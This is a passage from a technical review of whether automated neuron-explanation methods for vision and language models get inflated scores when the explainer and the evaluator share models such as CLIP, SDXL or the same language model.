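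3. CLIP-Dissect compares the neuron's responses with every column of the table and outputs the word that matches best.

The comparison in the last step uses SoftWPMI, which first converts similarities into probabilities:

p(t | x) = exp(10·P(x, t)) / Σ exp(10·P(x, t′)), where the sum runs over every word t′ in the list.

Each picture also gets a weight w(x), the assumed chance that it shows what the neuron detects. The weight falls in a straight line from 0.998 for the picture with the strongest response to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The score of a word is then

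S(t) = Σ log(1 + w(x)·(p(t | x) − 1)) − log p(t),

where the sum runs over the pictures, and p(t) measures how well the word fits the strongest pictures of an average neuron in the same layer.

The neuron therefore affects the sum only by ranking the pictures and selecting the top 100. All of the score's information about what those pictures mean comes from CLIP. The term p(t) partly corrects for CLIP's mistakes, because a word that CLIP matches to almost any picture will fit most neurons in the layer and lose its advantage. It does little when CLIP wrongly matches a word to the kind of picture that activates this neuron.

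Oikarinen and Weng ran CLIP-Dissect on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 using pictures from CIFAR-100, which has no birds or dogs. CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct name to 22 of 59 neurons for bird species and 46 of 118 for dog breeds. It correctly labelled two heron neurons from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP's associations between words and pictures were enough to find the right label even though no picture showed the concept. But CLIP-Dissect cannot distinguish helpful associations from misleading ones.

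Some of its labels for early layers are misleading. Oikarinen and Weng report the label "zebra" for a neuron that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" for one that probably detects blue. Human annotators also made the second mistake, so it isn't specific to CLIP.

### Where CLIP can enter an evaluator

An evaluator can use CLIP in at least four ways: as part of the image generator, to help choose the generator and its prompt, to compare a label with a known correct answer, and as a simulator that predicts the neuron's responses.

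#### Inside the image generator

An image generator needs a text encoder to turn its prompt into numbers. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator with two text encoders, CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG. SDXL receives 2,048 numbers for each token in the prompt. Judging by the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, which used only CLIP ViT-L, that encoder supplies 768 of them and OpenCLIP supplies the other 1,280. OpenCLIP also supplies a summary of the whole prompt. All the information SDXL receives about the prompt therefore comes from models of the CLIP family.

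FLUX.1, which Zaigrajew and colleagues used in place of SDXL in LINE, depends less on CLIP. According to *NanoFLUX* (2026), its two text encoders are T5-XXL, a language model with 5 billion parameters, and CLIP-Large, with 120 million. T5 encodes each token of the prompt, while CLIP summarises the prompt in a single vector that adjusts the generator's layers. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) lists the same two encoders. *ASemConsist* (2025) describes FLUX as relying on T5 alone, perhaps because only T5 encodes the prompt token by token.

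A newer model, FLUX.2-klein, seems to avoid CLIP's text encoder. *ImageTTS* (2026) lists the model's three components as a text encoder from the Qwen3 family of language models, an autoencoder that compresses images, and the transformer that generates them.

| Generator | Text encoders | What comes from the CLIP family |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | The whole reading of the prompt |
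| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | The whole reading of the prompt |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | The whole reading of the prompt |
| FLUX.1 | T5-XXL and CLIP-Large | One summary vector |
| FLUX.2-klein | Qwen3 | Nothing |

Kopf and colleagues also tried the image generator Stable Cascade. Anyone considering it as an independent replacement for SDXL should check its text encoder first.

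A generator with a CLIP text encoder inherits only some of CLIP's errors. CLIP-Dissect uses both of CLIP's encoders, but SDXL uses only the text encoder. So if CLIP's image encoder mistakes red tiles for brick, SDXL isn't affected. But if the text encoder encodes "bakery" and "brick wall" very similarly, SDXL may produce brick when the prompt asks for a bakery. SDXL's own training on captioned images could correct this or make it worse.

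#### As the measure for choosing a generator and prompt

Kopf and colleagues chose CoSy's image generator and prompt by generating pictures of 50 ImageNet classes and measuring their similarity to real photographs of the same classes with CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller version of CLIP. SDXL with the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" scored highest, at 0.72, while Stable Cascade scored 0.69 with the same prompt. This method could in principle select a generator whose pictures score well with CLIP rather than one that portrays concepts accurately.

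Using CLIP to choose the image generator and prompt probably made little difference. Kopf and colleagues also measured similarity by the distance between pixel values and by LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference that uses another vision network. SDXL did better than Stable Cascade on both measures for all five prompts on ImageNet, so a selection without CLIP would have led to the same generator. It might have led to a slightly different prompt, because pixel distance was slightly lower (better) for the simpler "photo of" than for the chosen prompt, at 7.94 against 7.97.

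#### As a judge of labels or a simulator

When a neuron's correct label is known, an evaluator can run that label and the explainer's label through a text encoder and measure their similarity. Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP's text encoder for this in their original evaluation of CLIP-Dissect.

CLIP can also act as a simulator, where its similarity between the label and each test picture is the neuron's predicted response to that picture. This is the closest form of sharing. If the explainer and simulator use the same version of CLIP on the same pictures, the simulator's predictions for a word are that word's column in CLIP-Dissect's table, so the evaluation would repeat the third step of CLIP-Dissect with a different formula.

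Zaigrajew and colleagues used SigLIP as their simulator instead. Like CLIP, SigLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder trained on captioned images, but its training scores each image-caption pair separately, while CLIP's compares each pair with the others in a batch. SigLIP has its own weights, so it won't repeat every mistake CLIP makes, but it may still repeat those that come from how people write captions on the web. If captions rarely mention a white background, for instance, both models have little chance to learn about it.

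### How a shared error raises a score

An error shared by the explainer and evaluator can raise the score of a wrong label under fairly narrow conditions. The explainer's model must associate a concept with a feature that real examples often lack. The neuron must respond to that feature, and the evaluator must make the same association when it generates or recognises the concept.

The "zebra" label for the stripe neuron doesn't meet these conditions. Real zebras have stripes, so any competent generator would produce striped pictures, and the neuron would respond to them whether or not the generator used CLIP. CoSy would give this wrong label a high score because it doesn't test stripes without zebras. This weakness of CoSy helps any explainer that names an object when the neuron detects one of that object's features, and it would remain with a different text encoder.

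The following hypothetical case meets the conditions. Suppose a neuron responds with 1 to pictures that contain exposed brick and with 0 to all others. Brick appears in 5% of the control photographs and 20% of real photographs of bakeries, but CLIP associates "bakery" with brick so strongly that CLIP-Dissect labels the neuron "bakery". The generator makes the same association, and 80% of its bakery pictures contain brick.

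If ties count as half, the AUC for this neuron is 0.5 + (g − c)/2, where g is the share of generated pictures with brick and c is the share of control pictures with brick. The label "bakery" scores 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.05)/2 = 0.875. With real photographs of bakeries it would score 0.575, so the error that CLIP-Dissect shares with the evaluator adds 0.30 to its score on this neuron. If another explainer labelled the neuron "library", and 20% of both real and generated libraries contained brick, that label would be equally wrong but would score 0.575 with either kind of picture.

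| Label | Share with brick, real photographs | Share with brick, generated pictures | AUC, real | AUC, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brick wall" (correct) | 100% | 100% | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| "bakery" (CLIP's error) | 20% | 80% | 0.575 | 0.875 |
| "library" (another error) | 20% | 20% | 0.575 | 0.575 |

An error like this could affect a ranking even if it occurred for only one neuron in ten. It would then raise CLIP-Dissect's average AUC by 0.03, as much as the largest gap between INVERT and CLIP-Dissect on the four convolutional networks in the 2024 comparison.

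Generating more pictures doesn't help. In Kopf and colleagues' tests with the close-up prompt, SDXL's pictures of an ImageNet class had an average CLIP similarity of 0.89 to each other but only 0.72 to real photographs of the class. The generated pictures evidently share features that the photographs don't, and these may well recur in most of the 50 pictures for a label. When Kopf and colleagues generated pictures for six classes from ten random starting points, the AUC hardly changed, with an average standard deviation of 0.0007. CoSy's scores are therefore repeatable, but they would also be repeatable if the generator put brick in every picture of a bakery.

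The error could also come from the training images. CLIP and SDXL both learned from captioned images, so both could have learned to link bakeries with brick even without a shared encoder. Replacing SDXL's text encoder would not remove that link.

### CLIP-Dissect under two text encoders

In the original CLIP-Dissect paper, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) measured how similar each explainer's labels for output neurons were to the correct labels, which are class names. They measured similarity once with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16 and once with mpnet, a sentence encoder that has no image component. Comparing the two sets of scores gives some idea of whether CLIP's encoder favoured CLIP-Dissect.

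The CLIP encoder could favour CLIP-Dissect when scoring wrong answers. When CLIP-Dissect misses the correct name, it chooses another word that CLIP scores as a good match for the same pictures. CLIP's text encoder is likely to place that word close to the correct name, so the miss gets more credit than an equally bad miss by an explainer that doesn't use CLIP. The mpnet encoder has no such connection with how CLIP-Dissect chooses words.

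The table gives the main results. Its settings column lists the pictures first, then the candidate words. Broden is Network Dissection's dataset of labelled images.

| Network | Explainer | Pictures; words | CLIP | mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Network Dissection | Broden; Broden | 0.6929 | 0.2952 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | MILAN | ImageNet; free text | 0.7080 | 0.2788 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | CLIP-Dissect | CIFAR-100; 20,000 common words | 0.7300 | 0.3664 |
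| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet; Broden | 0.7393 | 0.4201 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet; 20,000 common words | 0.7900 | 0.5257 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet; ImageNet class names | 0.9902 | 0.9746 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | Network Dissection | Broden; Broden | 0.8887 | 0.6697 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | CLIP-Dissect | Broden; Broden | 0.9106 | 0.7024 |

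CLIP-Dissect scores highest under both encoders in every setting that Oikarinen and Weng tried. This is a cleaner swap test than the one on LINE because it changes only the evaluator, not the labels.

The size of CLIP-Dissect's lead is harder to compare, because CLIP's similarities lie in a narrower range than mpnet's. A rough solution is to divide the lead by the gap between the best competitor's score and a perfect score of 1. On the ResNet-50 with 20,000 words, this gives 28% under CLIP and 33% under mpnet. On the Places365 network, it gives 20% under CLIP and 10% under mpnet. The first result gives no sign that CLIP's encoder favours CLIP-Dissect, while the second is consistent with a modest bias. Neither is precise enough to establish whether there is one.

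The order of MILAN and Network Dissection depended on the encoder. MILAN beat Network Dissection by 0.015 under CLIP and lost by 0.016 under mpnet, so an evaluation with a single encoder could have ranked either one higher.

Labels can be checked without an encoder by comparing them with the correct class names. Oikarinen and Weng did this for the 267 neurons in the Places365 network whose class names appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the correct name for 58.05% of them and Network Dissection for 43.82%, a difference of about three standard errors. Both explainers used the same pictures and words, and Network Dissection also had Broden's human labels. This is good evidence that CLIP made CLIP-Dissect's labels more accurate for these neurons.

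The second encoder controls only for how the evaluator compares two labels, not for earlier choices that favoured CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and Weng selected SoftWPMI from four formulas after testing them on the ResNet-50's output neurons, the same neurons as in the table. On these neurons, SoftWPMI found the correct class name for 77% on average, compared with 10% for the worst formula, cosine similarity. Some of CLIP-Dissect's lead on this network may come from that selection. The Places365 result is less open to this objection.

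Output neurons also represent named classes, which suits an explainer that chooses from a list of words. Oikarinen and Weng tested labels for hidden neurons indirectly on the ResNet-50. For each picture, they took the neuron in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the network's predicted class and guessed the class whose name was most similar to that neuron's label. The guess was right for 10.28% of pictures with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.36% with Network Dissection's and 2.31% with MILAN's. They averaged similarity scores from CLIP and mpnet, so CLIP still had half the weight. Separate results for the two encoders would have shown whether CLIP-Dissect's lead depended on CLIP.

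### Replacing LINE's image generator

LINE keeps the concept whose generated pictures activate the neuron most strongly, so it could benefit directly when CoSy generates its pictures with the same model. The most direct measurement of this effect comes from Zaigrajew and colleagues, who replaced SDXL with FLUX.1 in LINE but kept SDXL in CoSy. Each cell in the table gives, in order, the scores of LINE with SDXL, LINE with FLUX.1 and the best competing explainer on that metric. The averages cover 100 neurons per network.

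| Network (training data) | AUC | MAD | Correlation with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.90 | 4.76 / 4.45 / 3.42 | 0.057 / 0.066 / 0.047 |
| ResNet18 (Places365) | 0.93 / 0.90 / 0.89 | 3.77 / 3.51 / 3.63 | 0.051 / 0.053 / 0.064 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.88 | 5.28 / 4.92 / 3.56 | 0.081 / 0.065 / 0.066 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.94 / 0.93 / 0.89 | 4.27 / 3.84 / 3.69 | 0.036 / 0.035 / 0.057 |
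| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.94 / 0.92 / 0.79 | 2.12 / 1.90 / 1.05 | 0.026 / 0.027 / 0.023 |
| DINOv3 (LVD-1689M) | 0.94 / 0.91 / 0.76 | 2.05 / 1.86 / 1.12 | 0.032 / 0.029 / 0.024 |
| Overall | 0.95 / 0.93 / 0.84 | 3.71 / 3.41 / 2.74 | 0.047 / 0.046 / 0.041 |

LINE's CoSy scores, AUC and MAD, both fall in all six networks when the image generator changes. If the change made no difference, each score would have a one in 64 chance of falling in every network. Overall, LINE loses about a fifth of its lead over the best competitor on AUC and nearly a third on MAD (0.30 of 0.97), the metric that LINE's objective matches most closely.

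Zaigrajew and colleagues write that LINE with FLUX.1 still outperforms the competing explainers. This holds for AUC in every network and for both overall averages, but not for MAD on the Places365 ResNet18, where LINE with SDXL leads the best competitor by 0.14 and LINE with FLUX.1 trails it by 0.12. The difference is small compared with the scatter between neurons, but it shows that the choice of generator can change which explainer ranks first when scores are close.

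Another result suggests that LINE's labels adapt to the generator. For 100 neurons of the Places365 ResNet50, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the strongest mean responses that LINE achieved with FLUX.1 and SDXL. The difference was not significant (p = 0.80), and the FLUX.1 responses were slightly stronger if anything. But on the same network, the FLUX.1 version had a CoSy MAD of 3.84 and the SDXL version 4.27. The labels found with FLUX.1 seem to activate the neurons about as strongly as those found with SDXL when each generator draws its own labels, but less strongly when SDXL draws both. A label can score best because of how one generator depicts it, since each has its own style. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe FLUX.1's pictures as the most cinematic.

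The overall correlations with SigLIP are nearly equal, which suggests that the two sets of labels are equally good, but two networks changed in opposite directions. With FLUX.1, the correlation rose by 0.009 on the ImageNet ResNet18 and fell by 0.016 on the ImageNet ResNet50. If the two versions' scores are treated as independent, the rise is about 1.3 standard errors and the fall about 2.2. With six networks, one difference as large as the fall could easily be chance. It could also mean that FLUX.1 led to worse labels for the ResNet50, which would explain part of the lower CoSy score there. On the ResNet18, AUC fell by 0.02 even though the correlation rose, as would happen if CoSy favoured labels from an explainer that uses the same image generator.

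The overall agreement isn't very precise either. The difference of 0.001 has a standard error of almost 0.003, so the data are compatible with a real difference of 0.005, which is nearly as large as LINE's lead of 0.006 over the best competitor on this evaluator.

#### What the replacement leaves open

The experiment changes LINE's generator but not CoSy's, so it can't show how every explainer's score would change if CoSy used a different one. It also provides little evidence about the effect of sharing CLIP, because LINE's FLUX.1 and CoSy's SDXL both contain a CLIP text encoder. The 0.02 loss in AUC measures the effect of sharing a generator, including its style and training data, compared with using different generators that both contain CLIP.

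CLIP-Dissect is LINE's strongest competitor on both overall CoSy scores, and its labels may also benefit from the CLIP encoders in SDXL. If so, LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect would have been larger with a neutral generator. CLIP-Dissect leads INVERT, which uses no labelling model, by 2.74 to 1.81 on CoSy's MAD but ties with it on the SigLIP correlation. A bias from shared CLIP encoders could explain this difference, but so could the change of metric.

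A more direct test would score existing labels from CLIP-Dissect and INVERT with CoSy twice, once using SDXL and once using a generator that has no CLIP text encoder, such as FLUX.2-klein. If SDXL favours CLIP-Dissect because of CLIP, CLIP-Dissect's lead over INVERT should shrink with the second generator. The two generators would also differ in training data and style, so the test would be more convincing with several generators of each kind.

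Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked some of LINE's labels by using an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the labelled object from real photographs. For two neurons of a scene-recognition network, removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the response almost to zero. This method tests whether the object itself drives the response, and it doesn't involve SDXL. However, they selected neurons that strongly matched their labels and didn't compare LINE with other explainers. The editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or changed unrelated parts of the picture, and changes in resolution may have artificially lowered some responses. The test supports individual labels but doesn't show whether CoSy ranks LINE too highly.

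### Labels that a generator draws badly

Generated pictures can also disadvantage an explainer. If a label is correct but the generator can't draw it, the pictures won't activate the neuron and the label will get a low score. MILAN is the clearest candidate for this bias because it often describes colours and patterns instead of naming objects. Kopf and colleagues obtained the following averages for MILAN, with standard deviations across 50 neurons.

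| Network (training data) | AUC, MILAN | MAD, MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 ± 0.23 | 0.69 ± 1.35 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 ± 0.23 | −0.08 ± 0.72 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.12 ± 0.76 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.91 |
| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.56 ± 0.28 | 0.44 ± 1.30 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 1.11 ± 1.67 |

These AUC scores are close to chance. On the ImageNet ResNet50, pictures generated from MILAN's labels activated the neurons slightly less than random photographs did. Labels such as "white areas" are hard to depict, but Kopf and colleagues say the problem also lies with the explanations, which should be understandable to humans.

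That reply works better for some of MILAN's labels than for others. One label they quote, "nothing", tells a reader very little about a neuron. But anyone can understand "white areas" and pick out pictures that contain them. The phrase is hard to draw because a realistic photograph has to show white areas of something, and the label doesn't specify what. A person can understand a label that a generator can't depict, but CoSy measures only whether the generated images activate the neuron.

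Some neurons do need labels of this kind. Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron in the first layer of a ResNet-152 that responds to white backgrounds. CLIP-Dissect missed this, which they attribute to its difficulty in focusing on the background. The label "white background" would be right, but CoSy might give it a low score. Here the CLIP-based explainer and the generator-based evaluator are weak on the same kind of label, so the evaluator would be poorly suited to exposing the explainer's mistake.

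CoSy's own checks don't cover this case. The true labels that scored 0.98 or 0.99 were ImageNet class names, such as "coffee mug", almost all of which are concrete things that SDXL can draw. The checks show that CoSy gives a correct label a high score when the concept is easy to depict. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that generators may do poorly on "white objects" and on concepts missing from their training data, and suggest that more specialised generators could help.

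Explainers that test their own labels on generated pictures are largely protected from this problem. When LINE tested "weighted axis" on the neuron it finally labelled "weightlifting", the pictures failed to show the concept properly and the label scored only 0.16. A label that scores this low is unlikely to become LINE's final one, whether it is wrong or just hard to draw. Describe-and-Dissect has a similar filter. MILAN has none, so its final labels include phrases that LINE would have discarded. The filter raises LINE's CoSy score even when it discards a correct abstract label and keeps a less accurate one that is easier to depict. Zaigrajew and colleagues mention the related limit that LINE needs models that cover the relevant concepts, which may not exist for medical or satellite images.

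The problem is likely to be worst in early layers, where neurons often detect colours and textures. Kopf and colleagues tested four explainers on several layers of a ResNet18 and found that scores generally fell towards the early layers, with MILAN and FALCON close to chance throughout. Worse labels probably explain much of this decline, since the paper's examples show explainers naming complex objects for neurons that detect simple patterns. But an explainer that correctly named the simple pattern might also have scored poorly, so the whole decline can't be treated as evidence of worse labels.

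The generator probably does not account for all of MILAN's deficit. MILAN also scored well below CLIP-Dissect when Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP and mpnet to compare labels with class names, which involved no generated images. Those comparisons are also biased, because a general description of a neuron will seldom resemble a specific class name. But they still show that MILAN's labels were often a poor match for neurons whose correct labels were specific objects.

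For simple visual properties, researchers could measure the size of the bias without any generator or labelling model. For example, they could compute the share of white pixels in thousands of real photographs and correlate it with a neuron's responses. A high correlation would support the label "white areas", so if CoSy scored that label near chance, the problem would be the generated pictures. Repeating this for other labels about colour and brightness would show how many of MILAN's low scores for such labels are undeserved. The method wouldn't work for labels such as "similar patterns", which no simple measurement can check.

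## When language models both write and score explanations

Language model neurons respond to text, so explaining them and evaluating the explanations requires a language model rather than CLIP or an image generator. Researchers often use the same model to write the explanations and to score them. That model's explanations might then score higher than those written by people or by other companies' models without being more accurate.

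### The explain-and-simulate procedure

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work builds on. It used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, in three steps.

1. GPT-4 reads the text excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, along with the neuron's response to each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short explanation.
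2. GPT-4 then acts as the simulator. It reads the explanation and some test excerpts, but not the neuron's responses to them. For each token it gives a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities, is the predicted response.
3. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual responses over the tokens of all the test excerpts together.

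In NeuronEval's terms, the simulator's predictions are the concept vector. A correct explanation therefore scores well only if the simulator interprets it correctly.

Most of the explanations scored poorly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, cite an average score of 0.151. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the work, reports that just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8.

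Bills and colleagues also had contractors write explanations, and these scored higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4 was also the simulator, so this is some evidence against a strong bias towards its own explanations. A weaker bias could still have narrowed the gap.

Changing the explainer is less informative. OpenAI reports that the average score rises with the explainer's capability. But GPT-4 was both the most capable explainer and the simulator, so the trend could reflect better explanations, a better match between explainer and simulator, or both. Larger models were also better simulators, although Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, note that none simulated as well as people.

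Bills and colleagues checked the correlation score against another measure, which replaces the neuron's real responses inside the network:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(mean)

D(predicted) is the change in the network's output when the simulator's predictions replace the real responses, and D(mean) is the change when the neuron's average response replaces them. Atkinson and Feucht say that correlation was a reasonable proxy for this score. The agreement is little evidence about bias, because both measures use the same simulator. People also preferred the explanations with higher scores, which is more reassuring.

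### Detection and fuzzing scores

Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two cheaper scores, which ask a language model yes-or-no questions:

- **Detection** shows the scorer an explanation and an excerpt, and asks whether the excerpt activates the neuron.
- **Fuzzing** also marks some tokens in the excerpt, and asks whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

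A common way to summarise the answers is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating excerpts and its accuracy on the other excerpts, so guessing gives 0.5 on average.

EleutherAI's software Delphi computes both scores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names Delphi and OpenAI's older simulation method as the two dominant systems, and reports that Delphi costs about 1/150 as much. This makes it practical to score the millions of features in large sparse autoencoders, so any bias in these scores would affect many published comparisons.

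### How a scorer could favour an explainer

Models from the same family may use a phrase in the same sense. If GPT-4 describes words such as "however" and "whereas" as "contrast markers", a GPT-4 scorer may be more likely than another model to interpret the phrase as intended. An equally accurate explanation from a different explainer would then score lower because the scorer misinterpreted it. Rewriting all the explanations in a common style should remove this advantage.

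**Shared errors.** Suppose a neuron responds to the names of ten drugs, six antibiotics and four antivirals. The explainer wrongly classes all ten as antibiotics and writes "names of antibiotics". A simulator that makes the same mistake predicts a response to all ten names, and the explanation gets a perfect score.

A simulator with better knowledge of medicine predicts a response to only six of the ten. When responses are rare and either on or off, Pearson correlation is about √(precision × recall). If the test excerpts mention no other drugs, precision is 1 and recall is 0.6, so the score falls to about 0.77. Rewriting the explanation wouldn't help here. Only a scorer without the same error would lower the score, and models from different companies may share errors, as CLIP and SigLIP may.

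An explainer can also write many drafts and keep the one the scorer rates highest, or be trained on such choices. It may then pick up phrases that raise this scorer's predictions but would mislead a person. This can happen even if the explainer and scorer are unrelated. LINE has a similar advantage on CoSy.

#### Self-preference

Language models sometimes give higher ratings to text they wrote, a tendency known as self-preference. *DECODE* (2026) warns that this may happen when the same model writes and scores explanations. The paper used three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) on features of the language model Gemma-2-9b, and gave each explanation three scores. It argues that these scores reduce the problem because the scoring model performs classification tasks instead of giving an opinion about quality.

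That argument works well when a scorer favours an explanation equally on all excerpts, because the neuron's responses determine the correct answers. Suppose a scorer answers "yes" 10 percentage points more often whenever an explanation is in its own style. It gets 10 points more of the activating excerpts right and 10 points fewer of the others, so balanced accuracy stays the same. Correlation doesn't change either if a simulator raises all its predictions by the same amount.

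Classification offers less protection against shared wording and shared errors, because these change which excerpts the scorer classifies correctly. Evidence that models prefer their own essays or answers is therefore a poor guide to these scores. The scores mostly don't involve that kind of judgment, and the evidence doesn't measure the effects of shared wording or shared errors, which could still matter.

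### Changing the explainer or the scorer

The most direct test would pair explainers and scorers from two model families in every combination. If each scorer scored its own family's explanations higher, relative to the other family's, than the other scorer did, that would be good evidence of bias. Each of the following experiments changes only the explainer or only the scorer.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini as explainers while keeping Gemini Flash as the scorer. They tested sparse autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. In separate experiments, they paraphrased the explanations or drew a new random sample of activating excerpts.

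They measured reliability as the share of score variation that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score after the change. They call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or above good. Purity, the fourth score in the table, measures whether only text that fits the explanation activates the feature strongly. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M, then the one for Apertus-8B.

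| Score | Different explainer | Paraphrased explanation | New sample of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.860 / 0.930 | −0.021 / −0.049 |
| Detection | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.178 / 0.071 |
| Fuzzing | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.349 / 0.162 |
| Purity | 0.480 / 0.289 | 0.650 / 0.849 | −0.010 / −0.078 |

Paraphrasing explanations hardly changes their simulation and detection scores, so an explainer probably gains little on these scores by sharing the scorer's wording. This evidence is weaker if Gemini Flash wrote the paraphrases, because every version would be in Gemini Flash's style. Fuzzing scores do change with the wording, but they are unreliable under every condition, so the changes could be noise.

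van der Ben and colleagues also say that researchers using different explainers would get similar mean detection scores. If Gemini Flash strongly favoured its own explanations, its mean should have been clearly higher than GPT-4o mini's. Better explanations from GPT-4o mini could have hidden such a bias, however, and only a second scorer could rule that out. The two explainers did disagree substantially about which features were the most interpretable.

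The last column shows that small comparisons can be unreliable. A new sample of excerpts changed individual scores so much that the old scores barely predicted the new ones, except for fuzzing, where they were somewhat predictive. Two explainers should therefore be given the same excerpts and the same test. Otherwise, a difference on a few features may come entirely from the sample.

#### A different simulator for GPT-4's explanations

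In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) changed the scorer instead. He took GPT-4's explanations for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons and simulated the neurons' responses with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between set answers instead of generating text. Jev's average correlation was 0.197, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 and 0.125 for Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model. When Chen shuffled the explanations between neurons, Jev's score fell to 0.017, so Jev did use their content.

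GPT-4's explanations therefore get their usual score even when GPT-4 isn't the simulator. This is evidence against a large benefit from shared wording, but it isn't decisive, because Jev may be a better simulator and GPT-4 could still interpret its own explanations better than another explainer's. Chen didn't test any other explainer on these neurons, so the experiment can't show whether a ranking of explainers would change.

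Jev's lead also depends on the measure. It disappears with rank correlation, where Jev averaged 0.074 and GPT-4 0.083. Jev's developer hasn't disclosed Jev's training data, so Chen can't rule out that it included OpenAI's published explanations and responses.

### An explainer trained on its scorer

The clearest case of training on the scorer comes from the research organisation Transluce, where Choi and colleagues built the explainer and simulator together. They described all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

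1. GPT-4o mini wrote many candidate descriptions for each neuron.
2. Choi and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to predict neurons' responses from randomly chosen candidates. They used this first simulator to pick the best candidates for new neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.
3. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and the second simulator selected the best one. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini to produce the selected descriptions.
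4. For the final database, the trained explainer wrote 25 descriptions per neuron, and the simulator again chose the best.

The simulator thus learned from GPT-4o mini's descriptions, and the explainer learned from the descriptions selected using the simulator. Selection made a large difference for individual neurons. In one example, five descriptions of one neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The highest-scoring description listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while two of the others referred vaguely to technical terms.

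Choi and colleagues compared the explainer with a human expert on 100 neurons. They recognised that their simulator might favour the explainer, so they scored the same descriptions again with Llama 3.1 70B, which they prompted but didn't train.

| Simulator | Explainer's average | Expert's average | Neurons where the explainer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
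| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The explainer outscores the expert with both simulators, but it's unclear whether its lead is smaller with the prompted one. The lead is 11% of the expert's score with the trained simulator and 12% with the prompted one, which suggests no bias. As a share of the distance between the expert's score and a perfect 1, however, the lead falls from 13% to 6%. The explainer also wins on ten fewer neurons with the prompted simulator, but with only 100 neurons, that difference is about 1.5 standard errors if the two counts are independent.

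The second simulator is only partly independent of the first, because both belong to the Llama 3.1 family. They may make some of the same mistakes about text, even though only one was trained on GPT-4o mini's descriptions.

The expert in the comparison, who co-wrote the paper, could also see the trained simulator's scores and revise descriptions to raise them. This gave the expert some of the same advantage as the explainer, but the expert made an average of three attempts per neuron, compared with the explainer's 25. Choi and colleagues found that the best score keeps rising with more attempts, although the gains diminish. The explainer's lead may therefore come more from its extra attempts than from better individual descriptions.

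Choi and colleagues made the final comparison on excerpts that neither side had used to select descriptions. This removes gains from luck in the selection excerpts. Those gains seem small, since scores on new excerpts differed by only 0.04 on average in a check on 100 neurons. Descriptions could still gain from the simulator's quirks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator could learn patterns that people can't interpret and give high scores to less understandable descriptions.

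Another of their results is more open to bias. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B explainer on descriptions from the GPT-4o mini explainer, and the Llama explainer scored slightly higher. But the simulator that scored them was also a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama explainer may have benefited from an extra round of selection, or from sharing its original weights with the simulator. A simulator from another model family could help distinguish between these two possibilities.

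### Why top-and-random sampling favours broad explanations

Neurons respond to few tokens, so a random sample of text may contain almost no responses to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on top-and-random samples. Testing on these samples takes less compute, but the samples leave out most of the text that would expose an overly broad explanation.

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that follows it and predicts a response to every "stop" will make few mistakes. Nearly every "stop" in the strongest excerpts follows "don't" or "won't", and the random excerpts will rarely contain the word.

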